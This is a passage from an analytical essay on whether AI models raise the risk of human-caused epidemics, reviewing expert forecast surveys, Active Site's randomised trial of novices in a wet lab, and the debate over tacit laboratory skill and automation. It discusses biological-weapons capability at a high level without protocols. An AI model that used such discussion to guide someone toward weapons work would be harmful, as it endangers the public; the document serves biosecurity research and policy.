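FRI could have separated these explanations by asking for one more forecast, on the assumption that a model matched the team on the VCT but was otherwise no better than existing models. A much higher forecast would mean that participants cared about troubleshooting itself, while little change would mean that they had treated the VCT as a proxy for general AI progress.

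### How far to trust the numbers

Someone who gives a human-caused epidemic a 0.3% chance in 2028 and someone who gives it 1.5% both expect a year without one. Such a year is only about 1.2% more likely under the first forecast than under the second. An observer who initially considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right would end the year at 50.3% to 49.7%. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 190 such years, with both risks unchanged, so in practice nobody will ever find out which forecast was better. The dates the participants forecast could be checked quickly, and those were wrong.

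Small probabilities are also hard to judge, so the ratio is at least as unreliable as the baseline used to calculate it. Few people have experience that would help them tell a risk of 1 in 330 from one of 1 in 1,000, yet a forecaster who chose the smaller baseline and kept the 1.5% would have reported a fifteenfold increase instead of a fivefold one.

FRI made explicit in its later survey that a "human-caused" event could be an accident, such as a laboratory leak, as well as a deliberate release. This affects how a change in a forecast should be read. Suppose a forecaster's 0.3% consists of 0.2% for accidents and 0.1% for attacks. If AI doesn't affect accidents, a rise to 1.5% means that the risk of an attack has increased thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%. For a forecaster who was thinking only of attacks, the same answers mean a fivefold increase. A third might expect AI to cause more accidents,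 because more well-meaning but poorly trained people would try difficult experiments. Opinions about the origin of COVID-19 probably matter too. Someone who believes it escaped from a laboratory has a recent example of a human-caused epidemic far above the threshold, and should have a higher baseline than someone who believes it came from animals, regardless of their views on AI.

The experts who answered may not be typical of their field. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critique on an online forum, points out that FRI invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 finished, or 3%. FRI had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People who will give that much time to a survey on AI and biological weapons probably find the subject more pressing than those who decline, though sceptics might also take part to make their views heard. The critique concludes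 that readers shouldn't change their views much because of the study. It expresses more confidence in a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited experts took part. That response rate is far higher, but 13 people is a very small sample of the profession.

The superforecasters' similar answers are somewhat reassuring, since FRI chose them for their accuracy in other subjects. The critique still seems about right that the 0.3% is a weak guide to what biologists in general believe, but it is less persuasive about the rise to 1.5%. A group that overestimates the initial risk could still be right that expert troubleshooting would increase it several-fold.

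Finally, participants answered as individuals. No sceptic had agreed beforehand that the VCT was a fair test, so none had committed to changing their view when o3 passed it early. One commenter on the forum critique also thought a single question about pandemics was too broad, and wanted to ask virologists about particular steps, such as whether first-timers could carry out key laboratory techniques.

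## Did a laboratory trial change experts' forecasts?

A high score on a virology test doesn't show that a beginner could do the work by hand. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies how AI affects laboratory biology, ran a randomised controlled trial to find out. FRI asked 77 people to predict the result before they could see it, and to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic. It asked most of them again after they learned the result. This is the closest thing in the uplift dispute to a measurement of experts' opinions before and after a test.

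### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 153 novices, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

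The novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, had to work out which materials they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up exercise in handling small volumes of liquid and an extra task on measuring RNA.

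The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from. The team registered its main measure before the trial started and a detailed analysis plan before learning who was in which group. The timing matters because the team changed some details along the way. For example, it lowered the standard for producing the virus after the trial had ended, but while still blind to the groups.

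Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |
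| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main measure, which was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five people did so with only the internet, and four did so in the group that also had models. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was a little wider and the p-value fell to 0.025. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing four tasks, because they considered each a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction, the kind that caused the argument over OpenAI's 2024 trial, would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would have been significant. But the model group also succeeded about six days sooner on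 average, so the benefit was probably real.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill and task difficulty. They estimated that AI models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main measure would have had with more successes. Still, it suggests that the models helped a bit, which is easy to miss in a headline about 5.2% and 6.6%.

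### How much uplift the trial could have missed

The team had planned for much higher success rates: 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, according to its simulations before the trial. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. The actual rates were 5% to 7%, so the same number of people provided far less information. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 out of 77, or about 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant.

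Hong and colleagues calculated the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, for two effect sizes. The internet group's odds of success were 5 to 71, or 5 successes and 71 failures. If models had doubled those odds (an odds ratio of 2), novices' success rate would have been about 12%, nearly twice the internet group's, and the trial had a 36% chance of detecting that. If models had tripled the odds, the success rate would have been about 17%, and the chance of detecting it was 73%.

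The trial is much more informative about the absolute numbers. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, as the median forecaster expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 points in favour of the models. The trial therefore ruled out anything like the 15-point gain that forecasters expected, but it did not rule out a doubling of the success rate, so people who think in differences and people who think in ratios can correctly draw different conclusions from it.

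Real attackers might do better or worse than the trial's participants. The trial was easier than a real project because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let people attempt the tasks separately. But the participants had only eight weeks and little practice in getting good answers from models. METR (2026), in reflections by one of the trial's co-authors, notes that 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped with failed experiments. It isn't clear that uploading images would have made a difference, because people who uploaded more of them, or used models more in general, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

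### What forecasters expected

FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts beside the trial team's planning figures. The last two columns compare the two success rates in each row.

| Source | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
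| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| Trial team's planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 21.6 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI models, and the team that designed the trial made a larger error than the median forecaster.

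Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters made the best forecasts and virologists the worst. The medians for absolute success rates clearly support this. When FRI scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest ratio of success with a model to success without one, 1.3, which happens to match the later pooled estimate for the core tasks. Dividing one group median by another is a rough method, but the virologists seem to have mainly misjudged how capable novices are in general, and may have been fairly close on how much a model adds.

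The differences between the groups could also be due to chance. FRI compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with the two expert groups, on their forecasts for both the model group and the internet group. None of the four tests was significant. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the model group (p = 0.065), while the test of superforecasters against experts on the internet group gave p = 0.727. These tests compare averages, so a few extreme answers can hide a difference between typical members. FRI therefore also repeatedly resampled the answers, and the three groups' medians kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. This moderately supports the ranking, but 17 virologists are too few to conclude that knowing the subject makes people worse at forecasting.

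People who do this work for a living expected almost a third of beginners to succeed with only the internet, perhaps because they have forgotten how many small things they once had to learn. The trial's participants also misjudged models. Between the second week and the eighth, those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that they were helping. Participants without a model may have found it easy to imagine one solving whatever problem they were stuck on.

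Forecasters have made similar mistakes about other uplift trials. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues at METR (2025) had 16 software developers do 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and specialists in economics and machine learning expected cuts of nearly 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. Hong and colleagues also cite research by DellaVigna and Vivalt on 100 social-science projects, where forecasters tended to overestimate the effects of treatments. Cybersecurity would be a good field in which to test this pattern. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157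 people hacking exercises and found mostly insignificant uplift, but no expert forecasts of that trial appear to be public. Forecasts for newer models may not be too high. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found, in a pilot on speeding up a piece of AI software, that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

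### How the forecasters reacted

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. By then FRI had told them the trial's results and shown them one another's forecasts. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast of the 2028 risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the forecasts covered a narrower range.

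That is a small change for such a surprising result. Forecasters lowered their estimates of the chance that novices could complete a full virus-making procedure much more than their estimates of the outbreak risk. They seem to have accepted the trial as evidence about laboratory skill, but to think that outbreak risk depends mostly on other things. Someone who expects attacks to come from trained scientists, or outbreaks from accidents in professional laboratories, has little reason to revise a forecast because of a study of undergraduates.

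The median is also weak evidence here. Parry and colleagues give the first survey's median for all 77 people as 0.3% in one place and 0.2% in a footnote. If the footnote is right, leaving out the 12 people who didn't answer the second survey changes the median as much as the trial did. The count of individual changes is better evidence, and it shows a clear shift towards less worry, with almost three people lowering their forecasts for each one who raised theirs.

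The cause of the changes is much harder to determine. Everyone learned the trial's result and saw the other forecasts before answering again, so the second survey reflects both. Someone who had given 5% and then learned that the median was 0.3% had good reason to lower their forecast even without the trial. Three months of AI news could also have influenced people, and FRI had no comparison group that answered twice without being told anything.

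Seeing other people's forecasts may have contributed to the changes, along with the trial's result. The 15 most accurate forecasters should have been the least surprised by the result, so they had the least reason to change their minds about the risk. If surprise had been driving the changes, a larger share of the other 50 people should have lowered their forecasts. But the share was 40% in both groups (6 of 15 and 20 of 50). This is weak evidence at most, because the accurate group was small and the comparison leaves out how much each person's forecast changed.

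The narrower range has a similar problem. Seeing the group's forecasts could have narrowed it, by giving high forecasters a reason to lower their estimates and low forecasters a reason to raise them, whereas a reassuring trial gives everyone a reason to lower theirs. The range in percentage points can also shrink without forecasters agreeing more. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. If every forecaster had cut their estimate by a third, it would have run from about 0.0033% to 0.67%, and the upper figure would still have been 200 times the lower one.

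FRI could have separated the two influences by adding a round of forecasts, asking for new estimates after revealing the trial's result and again after showing people each other's answers. Or it could have split the panel at random and shown one half only the result, though with 77 people each half would have been small.

### The next trial

FRI also asked forecasters to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the model group completed the core tasks and only 5% of the internet group did, the median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 would be 0.7%. It would be 1.3% if half of the model group succeeded, and 0.3% if 5% of the model group did.

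Forecasters thought that a fivefold increase in novices' success would slightly more than double the risk, and that a tenfold increase would roughly quadruple it. These estimates show how much of the danger they attribute to the obstacle that the trial measured. The risk should rise in proportion to the success rate if novices' lack of laboratory skill were the only obstacle to an outbreak, and stay flat if it made no difference. The forecasts fall between these two cases.

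The forecasters didn't expect anything near 25%, however. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of a model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Half of all forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a range only slightly wider than the 1.3 percentage points that one person represents in a group of 77. The forecasters had similar best guesses, though each could still have been quite unsure.

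A 25% success rate would therefore be a red flag in FRI's sense, but a weak crux. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an outbreak at 0.3%, would raise it to 0.7% if the repeat found 25% against 5%, and thinks that result has a 5% chance. They should expect the repeat to remove only about half a per cent of their uncertainty about an outbreak, because most of the time it would only confirm their belief that models don't help novices very much.

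The 7% forecast may be too low. In November 2026, long after these forecasts, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes they had found in the advice given to participants. Experts in FRI's earlier survey had also predicted a date for the VCT that was years too late. But forecasters had already overestimated the result of this trial once, so 7% may be a sensible correction.

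Active Site appears to have run the repeat or a similar study. Its job advertisement, *Research Protocol Technician*, offered people with little laboratory experience eight weeks of work from 26 June to 21 August 2026. They would grow cells, assemble DNA and insert it into cells. All of them would have ordinary internet search, and some would also have AI. Active Site then advertised a second round, from 24 September to 20 November. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its call for research fellows, *Active Site*, that the data come from "a new 2026 novice uplift study". No results seem to have been published as of early December 2026.

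According to both advertisements for the new study, participants would work alongside about 40 others. If that was everyone in a round, the two rounds together would have fewer participants than the 2025 trial. A study that small could still detect a jump to 25% fairly often, but it would have little chance of telling 7% from 12%. Active Site may compensate by combining data from different years. MATS lists a project to build a statistical model of how participants would have done with a different AI model.

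Repeating such trials is expensive, though perhaps less so than people assume. METR says the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, but that time was a bigger obstacle, because the trial took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading AI models came out while it was running. METR's co-author proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still a good guide, and considers forecasts made in advance a very useful reference point.

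### Two panels and one baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute's two surveys of biological risk produced the same baseline from different panels, which is hard to explain. The median expert on the first panel had forecast that the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached a VCT score that o3 achieved in April 2025. But the second panel, surveyed later that year, had a median of 0.3%. Its members didn't yet know the result of Active Site's trial, so the trial can't have kept the figure down.

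The second panel may have forecast a lower risk because its members were less worried to begin with. If they had reacted to o3 by raising their forecasts fivefold, as the first panel said it would, they must have started from about 0.06% to reach 0.3%. Panels like these do include people with forecasts that low, but chance alone is very unlikely to have picked enough of them. Three quarters of the second panel gave 1% or less. If half of the relevant experts believed that the risk was 1.5% or more, the probability of getting that result from a random sample of 77 would be well under 1 in 10,000. Since neither panel was a random sample, differences in recruitment could still account for some of the gap. Critics of the first study pointed out that its experts were a small, self-selected group, and the second panel included a larger share of superforecasters. But superforecasters in the first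 panel had given similar answers to the experts, so having more of them shouldn't have made much difference.

The second survey also defined the event more broadly. It counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed at least 100,000 people, and it explicitly included accidents. A broader definition can't make an event less likely, so any effect of the wording should have raised the second panel's forecasts.

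The remaining possibility is that people don't act on their conditional forecasts. Asking how much one development would matter draws attention to it and encourages people to answer something other than "not at all". When the development happens, many other things are happening too, and people may never revise the number they gave for 2028. The second panel's answers hint at this. Before seeing the trial's result, the panel's median forecaster expected 27% of novices with 2025 models to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. Yet when FRI asked about a 2026 trial in which 25% succeeded, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. Forecasters seem to have more than doubled their estimate when a question singled out roughly the success rate they already expected.

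The forecasts may be more consistent than they seem. In the hypothetical 2026 trial, only 5% of the internet group succeeded, which implied a fivefold uplift, whereas the original forecasts implied a little over twofold. Medians can also come from different people, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent.

Safeguards may also explain part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in the first survey's influenza scenario, the median expert's forecast fell by about two thirds if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By the time of the second survey, Anthropic and OpenAI had put extra protections on some of their models, although nothing like universal screening was in force. A forecaster who raised their estimate because of o3 and lowered it because of those protections could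 reasonably have ended up near 0.3%, though it would be something of a coincidence if the two changes had cancelled out for the median forecaster.

The wording does not explain the gap, and differences in recruitment look too small to explain it. Most likely, the 1.5% forecast overstated how much a test result would change experts' views in practice, and the new safeguards explain some of the gap. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to use conditional forecasts as commitments, because a government that read the first study might have expected experts to become five times as worried in April 2025.

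FRI has the data for a better check, which is to compare, person by person, how forecasters said they would update with how they did. Before the trial's result was known, it asked the second panel how different results would change their forecasts of the outbreak risk, and 65 of those people later gave a new forecast. The published medians are somewhat encouraging, since forecasters gave 0.3% on the assumption that 5% of novices would succeed, and 0.2% after learning that 5.2% had. But this was an easy test because consistency required little change in their forecasts. It would be much harder if Active Site's 2026 results turn out to be much higher than 7%, because the same forecasters would have to raise their estimates to remain consistent.

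## Does hands-on laboratory skill still stand in a novice's way?

In Active Site's trial, about 5% of novices with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. One explanation is that both groups lacked tacit knowledge. If a lack of practical skill stops untrained people, better advice from a chatbot won't get them much further, but otherwise a better model may be all they need. This question is probably the clearest unresolved crux in the dispute over uplift, because the answer matters to both sides and researchers could test it in a laboratory.

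### Why skill might be a barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, bases her argument on the history of state weapons programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that a written protocol contains only the knowledge its writers could put into words. Even after the weapon's designers came to help at the Soviet anthrax plant, adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments, and the plant's final weapon differed from the original.

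In her account, much of this knowledge doesn't belong to any one person. Individuals have skills they may not be aware of, which others pick up by working next to them for a long time. A team knows things that no single member fully knows, and tends to lose that knowledge when it splits up. How an organisation arranges its work can also help or prevent learning. Secrecy makes all of this harder. A novice working alone with a chatbot would therefore lack not only manual skill but also the colleagues, team and organisation that this knowledge depends on.

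Olvera makes a similar case about individuals in *Tacit Knowledge*. Biologists learn by apprenticeship, as plumbers and surgeons do, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to handle small volumes of liquid properly. Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had about $1 billion and included microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Its specialists had no experience with the particular steps involved.

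A reader who had worked with DNA replied that Olvera was exaggerating. The reader thought that basic coordination and first-year university chemistry are enough for most of this work, and that Aum was freakishly incompetent. Active Site's results support the reader on the simplest skill, since about four in five novices passed the warm-up exercise in handling small volumes, but the results don't support the idea that the rest is easy.

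### Why it might not be

Brent and McKelvey don't think tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier. In *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their RAND report, they define it as whatever a technical project needs that people can't easily articulate. They divide it into capabilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model could put useful guidance on each into words. As evidence, they cite the virology guidance they got from three 2024 models.

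Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. Breivik had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on information from the internet, but managed every stage from the first idea to the attack. His notes show that following instructions wasn't enough, and he repeatedly had to choose between alternatives and work out why something had failed. Brent and McKelvey think this work was more complex than the laboratory procedures that researchers use with animal viruses.

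Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If tacit knowledge is whatever nobody has managed to put into words, a skill stops being tacit once a model describes it well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some of their tacit knowledge into words, but thinks analysts who define it as a set of laboratory tips leave out most of it. No one can tell from either definition whether a novice with a good description will succeed.

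### How far the history carries over

Breivik's case shows that a person can do demanding technical work without training, but it is very weak evidence of how many people could. Researchers know about Breivik because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up are much less likely to have left a record.

Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually doesn't matter in chemistry, whereas a stray microbe in a culture multiplies. Two procedures that look equally complex can therefore fail at very different rates. Brent and McKelvey's comparison between the two kinds of work is an informed judgement, but it doesn't measure how often beginners succeed at each.

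Another problem with the example is that Breivik did all this without AI. If the case does carry over to biology, the internet was already enough for a sufficiently determined person in 2011. That would suggest that the baseline risk is high, but it would leave less for a model to add. Brent and McKelvey could answer that few people are so persistent and that a model reduces the persistence needed. This is plausible, but Breivik's case can't be evidence for it because he didn't use a model.

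The Soviet example has the opposite problem, because the staff at the plant had documents to consult, while a novice today can describe a failed experiment to a model and ask what went wrong. That might help with work like the three years spent adapting a process to a new site. State programmes also wanted large quantities and dependable weapons, which a small group may not need. But those programmes had money, trained staff and no reason to fear the police, and they still struggled.

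Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has two replies to the suggestion that models change this. The first is that novices would miss a model's errors, which matters less as models make fewer of them. The second is that even perfect instructions don't give anyone the skill to follow them or adjust them to local conditions. The second is the better argument to test because it would still apply to a model that never made a mistake.

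### Smaller laboratory studies

The closest thing to a second trial is a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each tried to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

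| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The lead in the first row is weak evidence that the model helped, because chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 26% of the time if the model made no difference. For the last row, the figure is 50%. Staff also helped anyone who was stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than the participants would have achieved alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most people managed it without AI. Their success is evidence against the view that all laboratory biology requires an apprenticeship.

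Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching people work. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and repeatedly got instructions from it to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers now think that uplift studies should record where and how people go wrong, and shouldn't aim for statistical significance. Those records would help explain uplift, but observations alone are unlikely to persuade a sceptic who expects none.

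The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more positive results but has published very little about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that novices in internal studies could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks when they had a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates for these tasks and no comparison with people who had only the internet, so the results don't measure uplift. Heavier use also may not be what helped, because persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. In Active Site's trial, heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells.

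### What happens when the hands are trained

No published wet-lab trial appears to have measured uplift among trained biologists. OpenAI announced that the Los Alamos work would test experts and novices, but the published pilot covers only novices.

The nearest substitute is OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a common and harmless method for joining and copying DNA. Trained scientists carried out its suggestions and uploaded the results, which the model used to propose more. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA.

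Most of the improvement came from a change in how researchers handle the cells, which alone gave a 36-fold gain. Researchers generally avoid this handling because they consider the cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it well. The model's advice therefore spelled out a practical technique that experienced people had been taught to avoid, which gives some support to Brent and McKelvey. But many of the other promising changes had smaller effects when the scientists retested them, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that even experts have to check a model's advice at the bench. No second team worked without the model, so nobody knows how much the scientists would have improved the method without it.

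Models from late 2026 still have trouble deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and hid what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The marking was based on what the laboratory did, so a sensible alternative could have lost marks.

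Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. This suggests that the most important tacit knowledge might be a sense of which question to ask, and that models may help people with some training much more than beginners. However, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that even professional researchers, who use AI a lot, get less help from it in the lab than elsewhere.

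### Two readings of a null result

People who think the barrier holds can point to the contrast between Active Site's result and results on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), models raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Active Site's novices worked in a laboratory with models that outscored most virologists on a written test, but hardly any of them finished. The obvious difference between the two studies is that Active Site's novices had to do physical work.

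The other side objects that the trial used old models, gave participants too little time and didn't test the people who matter. The objection about old models has the best evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues give an example in which a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right. If the models in the trial gave wrong advice, the trial couldn't show whether good advice would have been enough.

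The results for individual tasks fit this explanation well. The models gave no advantage in assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right pieces and method. They seemed to help most with growing cells, where hands-on skill should matter more. If lack of skill were the whole problem, we would expect the opposite. But the differences were small enough that this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

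Suppose someone undecided starts with a 50% chance that skill is the barrier and advice makes no difference, a 25% chance that good advice triples a novice's odds of success and the models gave it, and a 25% chance that good advice would help but the models' advice was bad. The trial had about a 27% chance of missing a tripling of the odds, and about a 95% chance of finding nothing significant if the models made no difference. By Bayes' rule, the three probabilities become 61%, 9% and 30%. The null result is good evidence against the idea that the 2025 models gave effective advice, but it raises the probability that skill is the barrier by only 11 points. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found should then reverse part of that increase.

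The objection that participants needed more time is weaker. Active Site reports that the model group did better on 16 of the 17 steps in the tasks, so perhaps more of that group would have finished with a few extra weeks. But the 17 results aren't independent, because they came from the same people, and someone who fails an early step often can't complete the later ones. The internet group would also have used the extra weeks, so more time would reveal uplift only if the model group gained more from it.

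Hong and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated what novices could do with more practice using models. They also think tests like the VCT may overestimate how much models help beginners, because experts write the questions in technical language. Both could be true, and they consider separating the two effects a key challenge for future studies.

Whether novices are the right people to study depends on numbers that nobody knows. If one person in a million wanted to cause an epidemic, a country of 100 million would have 100 such people. If 50,000 people in that country were trained biologists, and they were no more likely than anyone else to want this, the expected number among them would be 0.05. A biologist would have to be 2,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk. That is quite possible if a novice's chance is close to zero. A group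 like Aum can also recruit specialists. But someone who objects that experts pose the greater risk has moved away from the claim that AI will let almost anyone build a weapon. Their view may be close to that of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who agrees that models may help experts diagnose problems with their experiments.

### Robots

Laboratory automation could make the dispute over hands-on skill irrelevant. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that partial automation may spread skills whose scarcity has historically been a barrier to weapons development. Even the most sceptical of the biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

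Robots are already useful for narrow jobs. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project that paired an OpenAI model with an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments there, according to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026). But experts told Teran that cloud laboratories, which customers use remotely, can automate particular workflows and can't yet switch between tasks as a human researcher does. Olvera adds that specialists have to recalibrate these systems for each new workflow, so a novice can't just rent one and tell it what to make.

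OpenAI's DNA project included a small test of how much a robot loses by working from written instructions. The robot carried out a standard method and one that GPT-5 had improved. The improved method was 2.1 times as efficient as the standard one when the robot did the work, and 2.4 times as efficient when a scientist did. However, the robot's experiments produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientist's. OpenAI thinks the robot needs more precise liquid handling and temperature control, and needs to reproduce the nuances of how people handle cells. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from a lack of tacit knowledge, but engineers have a reasonable idea of where to look for it.

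The disagreement about robots is mostly over timing. Teran expects that systems that design experiments, run them and learn from the results could emerge within two to five years, and may remove the need for wet-lab expertise. Olvera's sceptics gave the timing only as "eventually". If an untrained person could get a general-purpose robot to complete an unfamiliar procedure without specialist help, both sides would have good reason to think manual skill no longer offered much protection.

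They could still disagree about the danger. Olvera thinks no legitimate automated laboratory would do the most dangerous parts of the work, but admits that this assumes proper regulation, which isn't in place yet. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about organisations would also still apply, because a robot that replaces a technician doesn't manage a secret programme or connect its stages.

### What each side would accept

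Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks for evidence from scientists who use AI in their own experiments about what they can do with it, what goes wrong and how they solve it. She suggests that the American National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health could work with them to collect it. This evidence would be valuable, but it wouldn't settle whether novices need laboratory skill, because the scientists already have it. She also wants assessments to cover the whole process of developing a weapon. No safe experiment could do that, so she could accept a large improvement among novices in a laboratory and still doubt that it mattered much, without contradicting herself.

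Brent and McKelvey ask for better benchmarks that test how well models can guide people through each element of success. In a June 2025 draft, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they acknowledged that it may already be too late for such benchmarks to make much difference. A low score would presumably reassure them about a particular model. But such a benchmark measures the quality of the guidance, and their opponents argue that good guidance isn't enough.

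Neither side appears to have said which laboratory result would change its mind. Several experts told Teran that researchers in general have focused on producing evaluations without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, which makes the results hard to turn into policy.

A better test might add a third group to a trial like Active Site's. One group of novices would have the internet, a second would also have a current model, and the third would have the internet and written instructions that experts had checked in the same laboratory for the same harmless tasks. The third group should do little better than the first if skill is the barrier, and far better if the barrier is a lack of good advice. In the latter case, the model group's position between the other two would show how close models are to giving that advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies a small gap between the first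 and third groups, while Brent and McKelvey's implies a large one. Each side could write down the size of the gap it expects before the trial starts.

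## Do benchmarks and planning trials measure real danger?

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence on AI uplift comes from people at a computer answering questions or writing plans that nobody carries out. Models clearly help people a lot with this work. Experts haven't settled the second big crux, which is how much these results tell us about harm in the world. Someone who thinks the work is close to the real task will see strong evidence of danger, while someone who thinks the real difficulty comes later, in carrying out the plans, will see very little.

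### Eight sets of questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports results from 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, spent two months answering written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single computing task, either with models or without. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

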